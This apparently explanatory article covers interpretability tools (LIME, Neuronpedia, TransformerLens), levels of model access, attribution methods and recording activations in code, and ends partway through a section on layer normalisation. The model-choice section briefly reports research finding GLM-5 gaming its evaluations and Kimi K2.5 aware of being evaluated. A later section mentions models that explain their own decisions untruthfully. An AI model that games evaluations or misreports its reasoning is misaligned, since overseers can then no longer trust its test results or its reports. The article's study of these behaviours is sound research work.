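# Interpretability tools and access to model weights: what TransformerLens, Neuronpedia and LIME reveal about model behaviour

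## What the tools do and what access each one needs

Interpretability is the study of why an AI model produces a particular output. Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model gave one answer and not another. Some interpretability tools score how much each word of the input mattered to the output. Others show the intermediate results of the arithmetic, or let a researcher change them and see how the output changes.

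Of LIME, Neuronpedia and TransformerLens, only TransformerLens requires the user to load a model's weights. LIME needs only a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. Neuronpedia is a website that depends on weights but keeps them on its own servers, so a visitor needs only a browser. Lists of software for people who have a model's weights often include all three tools, which is wrong for LIME and misleading for Neuronpedia. Someone checking a model that its developer keeps private may still be able to use LIME, but not TransformerLens.

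### Where the tools come from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) at the University of Washington in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to run the model on chosen inputs and read the outputs, without access to its internals. The method treats the model as an unknown function f, where f(x) is the probability that the input x belongs to some class, or a yes or no. LIME deletes parts of the input, records the new values of f, and fits a simple model to them. The same code can therefore explain a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees), a neural network, or a commercial model behind a web interface.

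LIME needs many predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered inputs to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a Google image classifier, took around ten minutes. Someone using a commercial model would notice the expense if it charges for each query, or the delay if it limits queries per minute.

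Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons (single internal units) of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For a while the site was a game in which players explained what each neuron responds to. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But he concluded that the game served one narrow research question, and in early 2024 he dropped it to build tools for researchers.

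Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now describes a public database of models' internal data and tools that need "no setup and no GPU" (the graphics processors on which large models run). Neuronpedia lists several dozen models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download the weights, even if the developer has not published the training data and code. Anthropic's Claude models are absent, although Anthropic researchers developed several of the methods on the site. Since March 2025, anyone has also been able to run a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own model, but this requires the model's weights.

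TransformerLens is a Python library for looking inside open-weight models. The user loads a model, and a single call runs a sentence through it and returns both the prediction and the intermediate results. The user can also attach functions that edit or replace those results while the model runs. Neel Nanda wrote the library in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding the existing open-source tools frustrating. He took much of the design from Garcon, a tool built by his former colleagues Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah. The current version can load 9,000 models, according to Larson (2026) in *TransformerLens 3.0*.

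### How a transformer predicts the next word

Unlike LIME, TransformerLens and Neuronpedia require users to consider what happens inside the model. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network. For example, a transformer might have to continue the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This text has five, one for each word. The model has a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. It looks up the five rows and adds numbers that mark each token's position to get its five starting vectors. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers.

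From here on, each position has a running vector that researchers call the residual stream. The model passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small has twelve), and every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. A layer has two parts:

- Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "is", a head computes a score for that token and for each earlier one, and the scores sum to 1. It then adds up material from all five positions in proportion to the scores and writes the sum into the residual stream at "is". If "France" gets a high score, information about France arrives at the end of the sentence, where the model needs it. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer.
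- The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a longer one, in GPT-2 small 3,072 numbers, pushes most negative values close to zero, shrinks the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are the neurons that Neuronpedia first catalogued.

If x is the vector at one position, a layer first computes x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′). The attention term also uses the vectors at earlier positions, and small rescaling steps keep the numbers in range.

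After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by an output matrix. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2 small). The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. A model that has learned the fact will give "Paris" a high logit. To write a longer text, the software picks a token, appends it to the sentence and runs the computation again.

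### Weights, activations and gradients

The lookup table, the matrices inside the heads and MLP layers, and the output matrix all consist of weights, which stay the same for every input sentence. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights.

Activations are the vectors that the model computes as it processes a particular input. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in the input changes the activations but not the weights.

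A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the logit of "Paris", changes when an input, activation or weight changes slightly.

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its activations and gradients. Running the model forward on a sentence produces every activation. Working backward from the output with the chain rule, which multiplies together the effects of all the later steps, produces every gradient. Someone who sees only activations and outputs may not be able to recover the weights or gradients. Suppose the last step of a tiny model takes an activation h = (2, 1) and computes one logit as w₁ × 2 + w₂ × 1, and an observer sees h and a logit of 7. The weights could be (3, 1), since 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, or (2, 3), since 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. The gradient of the logit with respect to h is w for this step, so raising the first number in h by one would raise the logit by 3 in the first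 case and by 2 in the second, and the observer cannot tell which case is true. The observer also cannot work out the activations for "The capital of Italy is" without asking whoever holds the weights to run that sentence.

In the toy case, a second, different observation would give two equations, which are enough to solve for the two unknowns. Real models have vastly more unknowns, but their developers worry that enough observations could reveal those too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite earlier work that recovered details such as the width of a model's internal vectors from output probabilities alone. They warn that access to activations and gradients could expose more, potentially even weights. So a company may hesitate to share activations even when it keeps the weights private.

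### Levels of access

Researchers usually describe access with three terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs and study the outputs, white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights, and grey-box access as limited access between the two.

Papers define grey-box access differently. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), it may mean no more than seeing the probability of an output as well as the output. Charnock and colleagues extend it to activations and fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses it to mean access to the logs and prompts of a deployed system, with no view of the model's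 internals. Papers also disagree about the written-out reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues count it as grey-box access in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. Because "grey-box access" doesn't tell readers whether an auditor saw any activations, it is safer to state what the user receives.

| What the user receives | Methods that become possible | Example |
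|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Test questions; searches by hand or by program for inputs that cause failures; LIME on yes-or-no predictions | A chat service |
| Outputs with probabilities | LIME on graded scores; searches for failures that follow small changes in probability; direct estimates of how likely an answer is, without drawing many samples | A commercial interface that returns probabilities |
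| Hosted internal access: activations on someone else's server | Reading activations; training a small classifier on them (a probe); adding a vector to them to push behaviour in a chosen direction (steering); replacing them with those from another run (activation patching). All of this depends on what the host offers | Neuronpedia |
| Weights | Everything above, at any point in the model; gradients of any quantity; fine-tuning towards any objective; copying the model and altering it for good | TransformerLens with an open-weight model |

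Hosted access and access to weights are less distinct than they look in a table. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the user can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, that is the only thing the user loses. The user could still compute gradients, fine-tune the model and study its internal mechanisms on the developer's machines.

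Existing hosts offer less than that. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) lists 34 standard points in a model where the software behind Neuronpedia can read or change activations. That is generous, but visitors can still use only the models and tools the site provides. A host can also withdraw access. The interpretability company Goodfire once ran a public interface for looking inside and steering Llama-3-8B, but by February 2026 it had deprecated both the interface and the API, according to a note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. A researcher who had downloaded Llama would have lost a convenient way to study it but would still have the model.

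Access does not always grow in the order of the table, either. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service, changing how the model behaved without holding its weights.

Access to a model's weights does not by itself include training data, source code, documentation or the results of the developer's own tests. Casper and colleagues put these in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Brundage and colleagues include training data in their definition of white-box access. By that standard, a person who downloads an open-weight model often has less than white-box access, because many developers publish the weights but not the data.

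### Three kinds of question

How much access a user needs depends on what they want to know. For example, if a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a user could ask at least three different questions about that answer.

LIME addresses only the question of which part of the input mattered. The user chooses an output to explain, such as the probability that the model continues with "Paris", and LIME compares the full sentence with versions that lack some of its words. If the probability drops sharply whenever "France" is missing, "France" gets a high score. Gradients can also be used to score the words, but only someone with the weights can compute them.

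A user may instead want to know what information the model holds inside, such as whether the vector at "is" already encodes something about Paris by the sixth layer, or only that the next word should be the name of a city. A list of word scores cannot show this. With TransformerLens, a researcher can record the vector for many sentences and train a probe to predict this information from it. Neuronpedia is quicker but less flexible. It displays which features are active at each token, where a feature is a direction in activation space that seems to represent one concept. Visitors can type in new sentences to test the label that someone has given a feature.

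A model can contain information that it doesn't use. The vector at "France" may well encode that the word is a noun, for example, but the prediction of "Paris" might not depend on that. To learn which internal step caused the output, a researcher has to change something inside the model and run it again. For instance, the researcher can record the activations for "The capital of Italy is", then run the sentence about France with one activation replaced by its Italian counterpart, and check whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it does, the model used information about the country carried by that activation. TransformerLens lets the user do this at any point where the library can attach a function. On Neuronpedia the nearest equivalents are steering and attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the estimated influences among features that led to one output. Steering is itself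 an intervention, but a careful user would test an attribution graph's estimates by intervening.

Because LIME's output is called an explanation, people can easily mistake its answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Its scores depend only on f, so two models that returned the same predictions for every input would get the same scores, apart from chance variation in the sampling, even if one reached its answers in a way that would alarm its developers. Casper and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem, in which a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

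## Explaining a single prediction with LIME and with gradients

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. For text, the formula has one number per word, and the user reads that number as the word's contribution. Someone with access to the model's gradients can calculate similar scores directly, usually with much less computation. The two methods can give different scores for the same prediction, and so can two runs of LIME.

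### LIME step by step

The user picks an input and the output to explain, such as the probability that a review is positive. LIME then proceeds in five steps.

1. It splits the input into input features, meaning parts that a person can recognise. For text these are the distinct words, and for images they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels called superpixels.
2. It makes altered copies by switching some input features off. For text, the software draws at random how many words to remove and then which ones. A row of ones and zeros records which words remain in each copy.
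3. It queries the model on every copy and stores the predictions.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the stored values from the ones and zeros, using only a few words.

The fitted formula is called a surrogate because it stands in for the model near this input. A word with a coefficient of +0.2 adds 0.2 to the surrogate's prediction when present.

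Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, g is a candidate surrogate from G, a family of simple models, and π_x gives the weights. The local loss L measures how badly g matches f near x. For linear surrogates it is the weighted squared error, the sum over all copies of π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where z is the altered text and z′ is its row of ones and zeros. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the surrogate simple. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the surrogate to K words by setting the penalty to infinity for any surrogate that uses more. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so they choose K words with Lasso (a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero) and then refit the coefficients by least squares.

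The weights come from a formula called a kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only copies nearly identical to the original get much weight. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, showed that for text the weight depends only on the share of distinct words removed. By their formula, at the software's default width, the weight is 0.98 for a text that has lost a tenth of its distinct words, 0.50 for one that has lost half, and 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths.

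### What LIME has caught

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out test posts, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept it. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

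In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

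These experiments show that LIME can expose a crude shortcut, but they provide less evidence about whether its scores are accurate when a model is doing something complicated. The best evidence for LIME's accuracy comes from simple models that people can mostly understand without it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on decision trees and sparse logistic regressions that relied on at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that LIME gives sensible answers for linear models and simple decision trees.

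### A review with two words

An invented example shows what can go wrong with a more complex model. A classifier gives the probability that a review containing the words "not" and "good" is positive. The probability is 0.20 with both words, 0.30 with only "not", 0.90 with only "good", and 0.50 with neither. A linear surrogate has three parameters, a constant and one coefficient per word, so it cannot match all four predictions exactly, and the size of each error depends on the weights. The table gives the surrogate's predictions under three sets of weights, each listed in the order of the rows.

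| Words present | Model | Equal weights | Weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | Very narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| only "not" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| only "good" | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Coefficient of "not" | | −0.45 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| Coefficient of "good" | | +0.15 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Fit score (R²) | | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

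With equal weights, the coefficient of "good" is the average prediction with the word minus the average without it, or 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15. As the kernel narrows, the version with neither word counts for less, until the surrogate passes through the first three points. The coefficient of "good" then approaches −0.10, and that of the other word approaches −0.70. Narrowing the kernel has turned "good" from evidence for a positive review into evidence against one, even though the model is the same.

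The cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one word depends on another. Adding "good" lowers the probability by 0.10 when "not" is present and raises it by 0.40 when "not" is absent. The surrogate has no interaction term, so LIME returns a single number between −0.10 and +0.40, which depends on the kernel width. A user who sees a bar chart with "good" at +0.15 cannot tell that the word sometimes lowers the probability.

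Changing the kernel width can also flip the sign of a LIME score with real classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's score for the word "came" in one document against the kernel width. The score was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which includes the default of 0.25. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper trained a random forest on simulated data in which the outcome rises and falls like a wave. At one point where the curve clearly slopes down, LIME gave a slope of −4.5 with a width of 0.08 and +0.64 with a width of 2, which is wide enough to take in the whole curve.

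### Choices that change the answer

The kernel width matters most, and nobody has a principled way to set it. For tabular data, the software sets it by default to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar, in the *LIME* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, finds no explanation for the 0.75. He considers the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with using LIME on tabular data, and can only advise users to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense.

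Choosing the kernel width that gives the best fit does not work. In the two-word example, the fit score rises to 1.00 as the kernel narrows, because the surrogate has fewer points to match. Kopper likewise objects that almost any surrogate looks good if "local" means a single observation. He suggests taking the smallest width at which the coefficients stay stable from run to run. He fitted 100 surrogates at each of many widths to a model whose true local slopes he knew. Below a width of 0.1 the coefficients varied greatly, and above about 0.7 they drifted towards an average over the whole data set. This range applies to his simulation and would differ for another model.

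The number of samples, 5,000 by default for text, affects how much the answer varies by chance. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients converge as this number grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and grows very quickly as the kernel narrows. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a user could not choose a sample size with it. The way the software draws samples also affects the result. The two-word example counts each version once, whereas a real run draws some versions more often than others, which acts like a second set of weights.

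The user also has to decide what "switched off" means. According to the LIME documentation, the text version by default deletes every occurrence of a word at once. For models that are sensitive to word order, another setting treats each occurrence separately and replaces it with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". Both settings produce strange text. In an April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, Ribeiro lists some variants of "I hate this movie" that the method would generate, including "I this movie" and "I movie". The explanation depends on the model's predictions for such fragments, which may not have appeared in its training data. For images, the software can grey out superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because no patch is responsible for the label.

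### Checking an explanation

A user can check for chance variation by running LIME several times with different random seeds. If the top words or their signs change, the explanation is too noisy to use. However, runs can agree even when the explanation depends on the width. In the two-word example, LIME could query all four versions, so every run at the same width would give the same result, but changing the width could still change the sign of "good".

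LIME also returns the surrogate's R² score and its prediction for the original input. A low score is a clear sign that a linear formula does not describe the model near that input, but a high score is weak evidence that it does if the kernel is narrow.

Deletion tests are more informative because they check the surrogate against the model. The user removes the words that LIME scored highly and compares the new prediction with the one the scores imply. Ribeiro's blog post does this with a random forest that gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about "atheism". LIME's scores for the header words "Host" and "NNTP" added up to 0.26, so removing them should have lowered the probability to about 0.31, which it did. In the two-word example, the test would have shown that the equal-weight explanation was wrong. A score of +0.15 for "good" implies that deleting the word lowers the probability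 from 0.20 to 0.05, but deleting it actually raises the probability to 0.30.

None of this helps much against a developer who wants to mislead. Molnar cites Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that people can manipulate LIME explanations to hide a model's biases.

### Text that the model writes

LIME explains a numerical output, such as a classifier's score or the probability that a language model continues a sentence with "Paris". It is harder to tell which words of a prompt mattered for a whole paragraph of legal advice. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a change after deleting a word may be due to chance. Two answers can also mean the same thing even if every word differs.

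*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a method for this situation that needs no access to the model's internals. The method samples a set of answers to the original prompt, then replaces one token with another that an embedding model places nearby and samples a second set. An embedding model turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. The method also turns the answers into vectors to measure how similar they are. If the answers to the changed prompt differ from the original answers by more than the original answers differ among themselves, the token mattered. The method repeats this with several replacements for every token and averages the results into one score per token.

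In one example from Rauba and colleagues, a model's answer to a request for legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. An auditor would want to follow that up. But they support the method with examples like this and tests of its settings, and don't compare it with any established benchmark because, they argue, none fits the task. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a prompt of 50 tokens, with five neighbours per token and 20 answers per neighbour, the model has to write 5,000 answers.

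Replacing a word with a neighbour also measures something different from deleting it. If the closest neighbour of "not" is "never", the swap may leave the answer unchanged, so "not" will get a low score even though the answer depends on the negation. The method is better at finding words that affect the answer when they shouldn't, like the name in the legal example, than at ranking the words that carry a prompt's meaning.

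### SHAP

SHAP removes the need to choose a kernel width. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, drawing on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. The rule adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each word the average change it causes. Adding "good" first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of +0.40, while adding it after "not" gives a change of −0.10. The average is +0.15, and the same calculation gives −0.45 for "not". The two scores add up to −0.30, the difference between the full review (0.20) and the empty one (0.50), whereas LIME's scores need not add up to this difference.

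With many words there are far too many orders to try, so Lundberg and Lee showed how to get the same scores from LIME's regression with a different kernel. For a text of M words of which a copy keeps s, the weight is

π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of M. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, so the surrogate has to match the model at both. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) notes that this kernel is symmetric. In a text of ten words, a copy that keeps one word counts as much as a copy that keeps nine. Under LIME's default kernel the first would count for almost nothing.

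With only two words, SHAP's scores always equal LIME's under equal weights, though with more words they generally differ. SHAP therefore also gives "good" a score of +0.15, which is an average of two opposite effects. Anyone who reads it as the effect of "good" in this review will get the direction wrong. SHAP's way of averaging is fixed and well understood, but the user still has to decide what to put in place of a missing word.

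### Gradients

Someone with the weights, or with a host that returns gradients, can calculate how the output responds to each input token without running the model on altered copies of the text. For "The capital of France is", one backward pass from the logit of "Paris" gives the gradient for every number in the starting vectors of all five tokens.

The user has to condense each token's gradients into one score, commonly the length of the gradient vector, which measures how sensitive the output is to that token. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, do this with models trained to answer yes or no to a description with ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. They take the gradient of the difference between the two answers' logits and, when comparing fields, add up the lengths over each field's tokens. Because lengths have no sign, the totals show which fields the answer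 is sensitive to, but not whether a field pushes it towards yes or no.

The two-word example can show how gradients relate to LIME. Suppose the classifier accepted words at partial strength, with n for "not" and g for "good" each running from 0 to 1, and that its probability followed

p = 0.50 − 0.20n + 0.40g − 0.50ng

This formula reproduces all four predictions. Its gradient at the full review (n = 1, g = 1) is −0.20 − 0.50 = −0.70 for "not" and 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 for "good". LIME approaches these values when its kernel is very narrow. *GLIME* (2023) generalises this connection in a single framework that covers LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients. In that framework, a gradient is the response to an infinitely small change.

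So the gradient gets the direction right for "good" in this review, and it requires no sampling or kernel width. But it measures the effect of an infinitely small change to a word's vector, which does not produce another word and may be a poor guide to the effect of removing the word. Gradients can also vary a lot between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over many points close to the input.

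A more serious failure occurs when the output has levelled off. Suppose a score equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 from then on, and the input is x = 2. The gradient is zero because a small change to x does not change the score. Yet removing the input, by setting x to 0, would lower the score from 1 to 0. A user who relied on the gradient would wrongly conclude that the input did not matter.

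### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by collecting gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, such as a black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way:

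IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example that levels off, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites their finding that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5%, so the method needs that many gradient calculations instead of the one that a plain gradient needs.

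For the two-word review, with the empty review as baseline, integrated gradients give −0.45 for "not" and +0.15 for "good", the same as SHAP. These scores are averages between the empty text and the real one rather than local to the real one, so "good" again looks like evidence for a positive review. The result depends on the baseline, as LIME's depended on the kernel width. With a baseline that keeps "not" and leaves out only "good", the score for "good" is −0.10. For images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This happens even if the model recognises an object by its black parts. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls the choice of baseline an open research question.

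Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a list of properties that any good attribution should have, and argued that only this method satisfies them. That claim was too strong as first stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite published counterexamples and give four sets of conditions under which the method is the only one of its class. Accepting one of those sets gives someone a principled reason to prefer integrated gradients, but doesn't tell them which baseline to use.

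One of the original properties is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. Plain gradients with respect to the input satisfy it too. So although computing these scores requires internal access, they show no more than LIME's do about how the model reached its answer internally. Access to gradients here makes the scores faster to compute and free of sampling noise.

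### Relevance patching

Users can also apply gradients to activations inside the model, which requires access to its internals. They usually do this to predict the result of activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. Testing thousands of activations this way is slow, so attribution patching estimates each effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. The estimate is inaccurate when the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of the full replacement.

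*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the multiplication but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is an older method that passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the parts that contributed. A gradient is built from the slope of each step in the network. Where a step bends or levels off, RelP instead uses the ratio of the step's output to its input. It also treats some quantities as fixed during the backward pass, including the scores attention heads use to weigh earlier tokens. The calculation still needs only one backward pass.

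In the example that levels off at 1, with an activation of 2, the slope is 0 and the ratio is 1/2 = 0.5. If the other run has an activation of 0, attribution patching predicts no effect, while relevance patching correctly predicts (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1. For a smaller change, to an activation of 1, the output stays at 1, but relevance patching wrongly predicts a drop of 0.5.

Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with the results of actual replacements on 100 prompts in eight language models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Qwen2 with 7 billion. Relevance patching came closer to the actual results, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP layers. Zhong and colleagues also found relevance patching the most helpful of the internal methods they tested when a model did not explain its own decisions truthfully.

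The method does not have implementation invariance, a property that *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) says LRP lacks. Two networks with identical outputs can get different scores if they are wired differently. This is reasonable when the scores are for activations, since different parts of each network may produce the output. It is a drawback when the scores are for words in the input, as in Zhong and colleagues' tests, because a difference between two models' scores may then come from how their developers built them rather than from what either model does with the words.

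## Loading an open-weight model and recording its activations

To study a model's internals, a researcher first has to run it and save the numbers it computes along the way. This takes a few lines of TransformerLens code and a laptop for a small model, but several servers and specialised software for the largest open-weight models. Mistakes are hard to notice in either case, because a vector from the wrong layer or token looks as plausible as the right one.

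### Choosing a model

Small models need little compute and are easy to share. Nanda argues in the introduction to TransformerLens that many open problems in the field need only a small model and a notebook in Colab, Google's online programming environment. It also helps to pick a model that already has interpretability tools. For example, training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, takes a lot of compute for a large model. Neuronpedia has announced ready-made tools for models including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, so using one of these models can save much of that work.

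However, small models may not show the behaviours that safety researchers most want to explain. The developers of vLLM-Lens, a tool for very large models, cite 2026 research that found GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) gaming its evaluations and Kimi K2.5 (a trillion) showing awareness of being evaluated. The research did not find these behaviours in smaller models.

Researchers have nonetheless mostly studied weak models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Better open-weight models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that cost and engineering difficulty were part of the reason researchers used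 weaker ones.

A small model is usually better for learning a method or checking whether a tool works at all. But a claim about deployed assistants needs evidence from a similar model, meaning a large one trained to hold conversations.

Most people download open-weight models from the website Hugging Face. Some developers require users to request access to their models there first. To load these models, which include Llama, Mistral and Gemma, TransformerLens needs the user's Hugging Face access token.

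### Recording one prompt

The following code loads GPT-2 small and records its activations for "The capital of France is".

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The capital of France is")
vector = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"][0, -1]
print(vector.shape)
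print(model.to_string(logits[0, -1].argmax()))
```

- The first line imports the part of TransformerLens that loads models.
- The second downloads the weights, if they are not already on the computer, and loads them. "cpu" tells the library to use the ordinary processor instead of a GPU.
- The third cuts the sentence into tokens and runs the model once. It returns the logits and a cache, which is a dictionary of recorded activations with a name for each.
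- The fourth picks one vector from the cache. Counting starts at zero, so "blocks.5" is the sixth layer, and "hook_out" is the residual stream as it leaves that layer. The 0 selects the first text, which here is the only one, and −1 selects the last token, "is".
- The fifth prints the size of the vector, which is 768 numbers.
- The last finds the token with the highest logit and turns it back into text. With a model as small as GPT-2, this may not be "Paris".

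The cache depends on hooks, which are functions attached to points in the model. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that at each named point the library places a component that normally passes its input on unchanged. A hook attached there receives the activation. The model carries on as before if the hook returns nothing, but if it returns a new tensor (an array of numbers) of the same shape, the model uses that instead. Researchers can therefore use hooks to intervene on a model as well as observe it.

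The call in the example attaches recording hooks for a single run. Users can also attach hooks by hand, but these stay in place until the user removes them. A forgotten hook that sets an attention head's output to zero would spoil every later run without an error message.

Recording every activation can use a lot of memory. For a 1,000-token text in GPT-2 small, at four bytes per number, the residual stream after all twelve layers takes about 37 MB. The attention patterns take about 576 MB, because each of the 144 heads has a score for every pair of tokens. Doubling the length of the text would double the memory needed for the residual stream and quadruple it for the attention patterns. To save memory, the user can pass a filter that selects which activations to keep.

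### Checking the outputs

Before trusting a recording, the researcher should check the model's outputs by loading the same model directly with Hugging Face's Transformers library, giving both versions the same token IDs, and comparing the logits. With full-precision weights, the logits should differ only by tiny rounding errors. A larger gap suggests a leftover hook, different weights or a mistake in the library. According to the TransformerLens contributor guide, a single GPU usually lacks the memory for two copies of a large model, so the researcher may need to save the first set of logits and unload the first copy before loading the second.

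The developers of these tools run similar checks. Larson describes a suite that compares each supported architecture in TransformerLens with the Hugging Face version. Lin reports that while validating interp-engine, the software behind Neuronpedia, on more than 50 models, his team found multiple incorrect outputs in other interpretability tools. Researchers therefore have reason to test even an established library on the model they are studying.

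Matching outputs do not guarantee that the recorded activations are the right ones, however. The model can compute every logit correctly while the researcher saves a vector from the wrong layer. Two versions of a model can also give identical predictions with different internal values.

### What changed in TransformerLens 3.0

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens had its own implementation of the transformer, HookedTransformer, and its developers had to fit every new architecture into it. Larson writes that each architecture took a lot of work and that any difference from the Hugging Face version could cause bugs. TransformerBridge, introduced in version 3.0 in April 2026, runs the Hugging Face model itself. A short adapter for each architecture specifies where the attention heads, MLP layers and other parts are, and the library attaches its hooks there. At release, 48 adapters covered the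 library's 9,000 models.

Old code still runs, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove HookedTransformer. The bigger risk for existing research is that the default treatment of weights has changed. HookedTransformer rewrote a model's weights on loading to make them easier to interpret, but TransformerBridge leaves them unchanged unless the user asks for the old behaviour.

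The rewriting concerns layer normalisation, the rescaling step that a transformer applies whenever a layer reads from the residual stream. For a vector x, it computes

LN(x) = w × (x − mean(x)) / s + b

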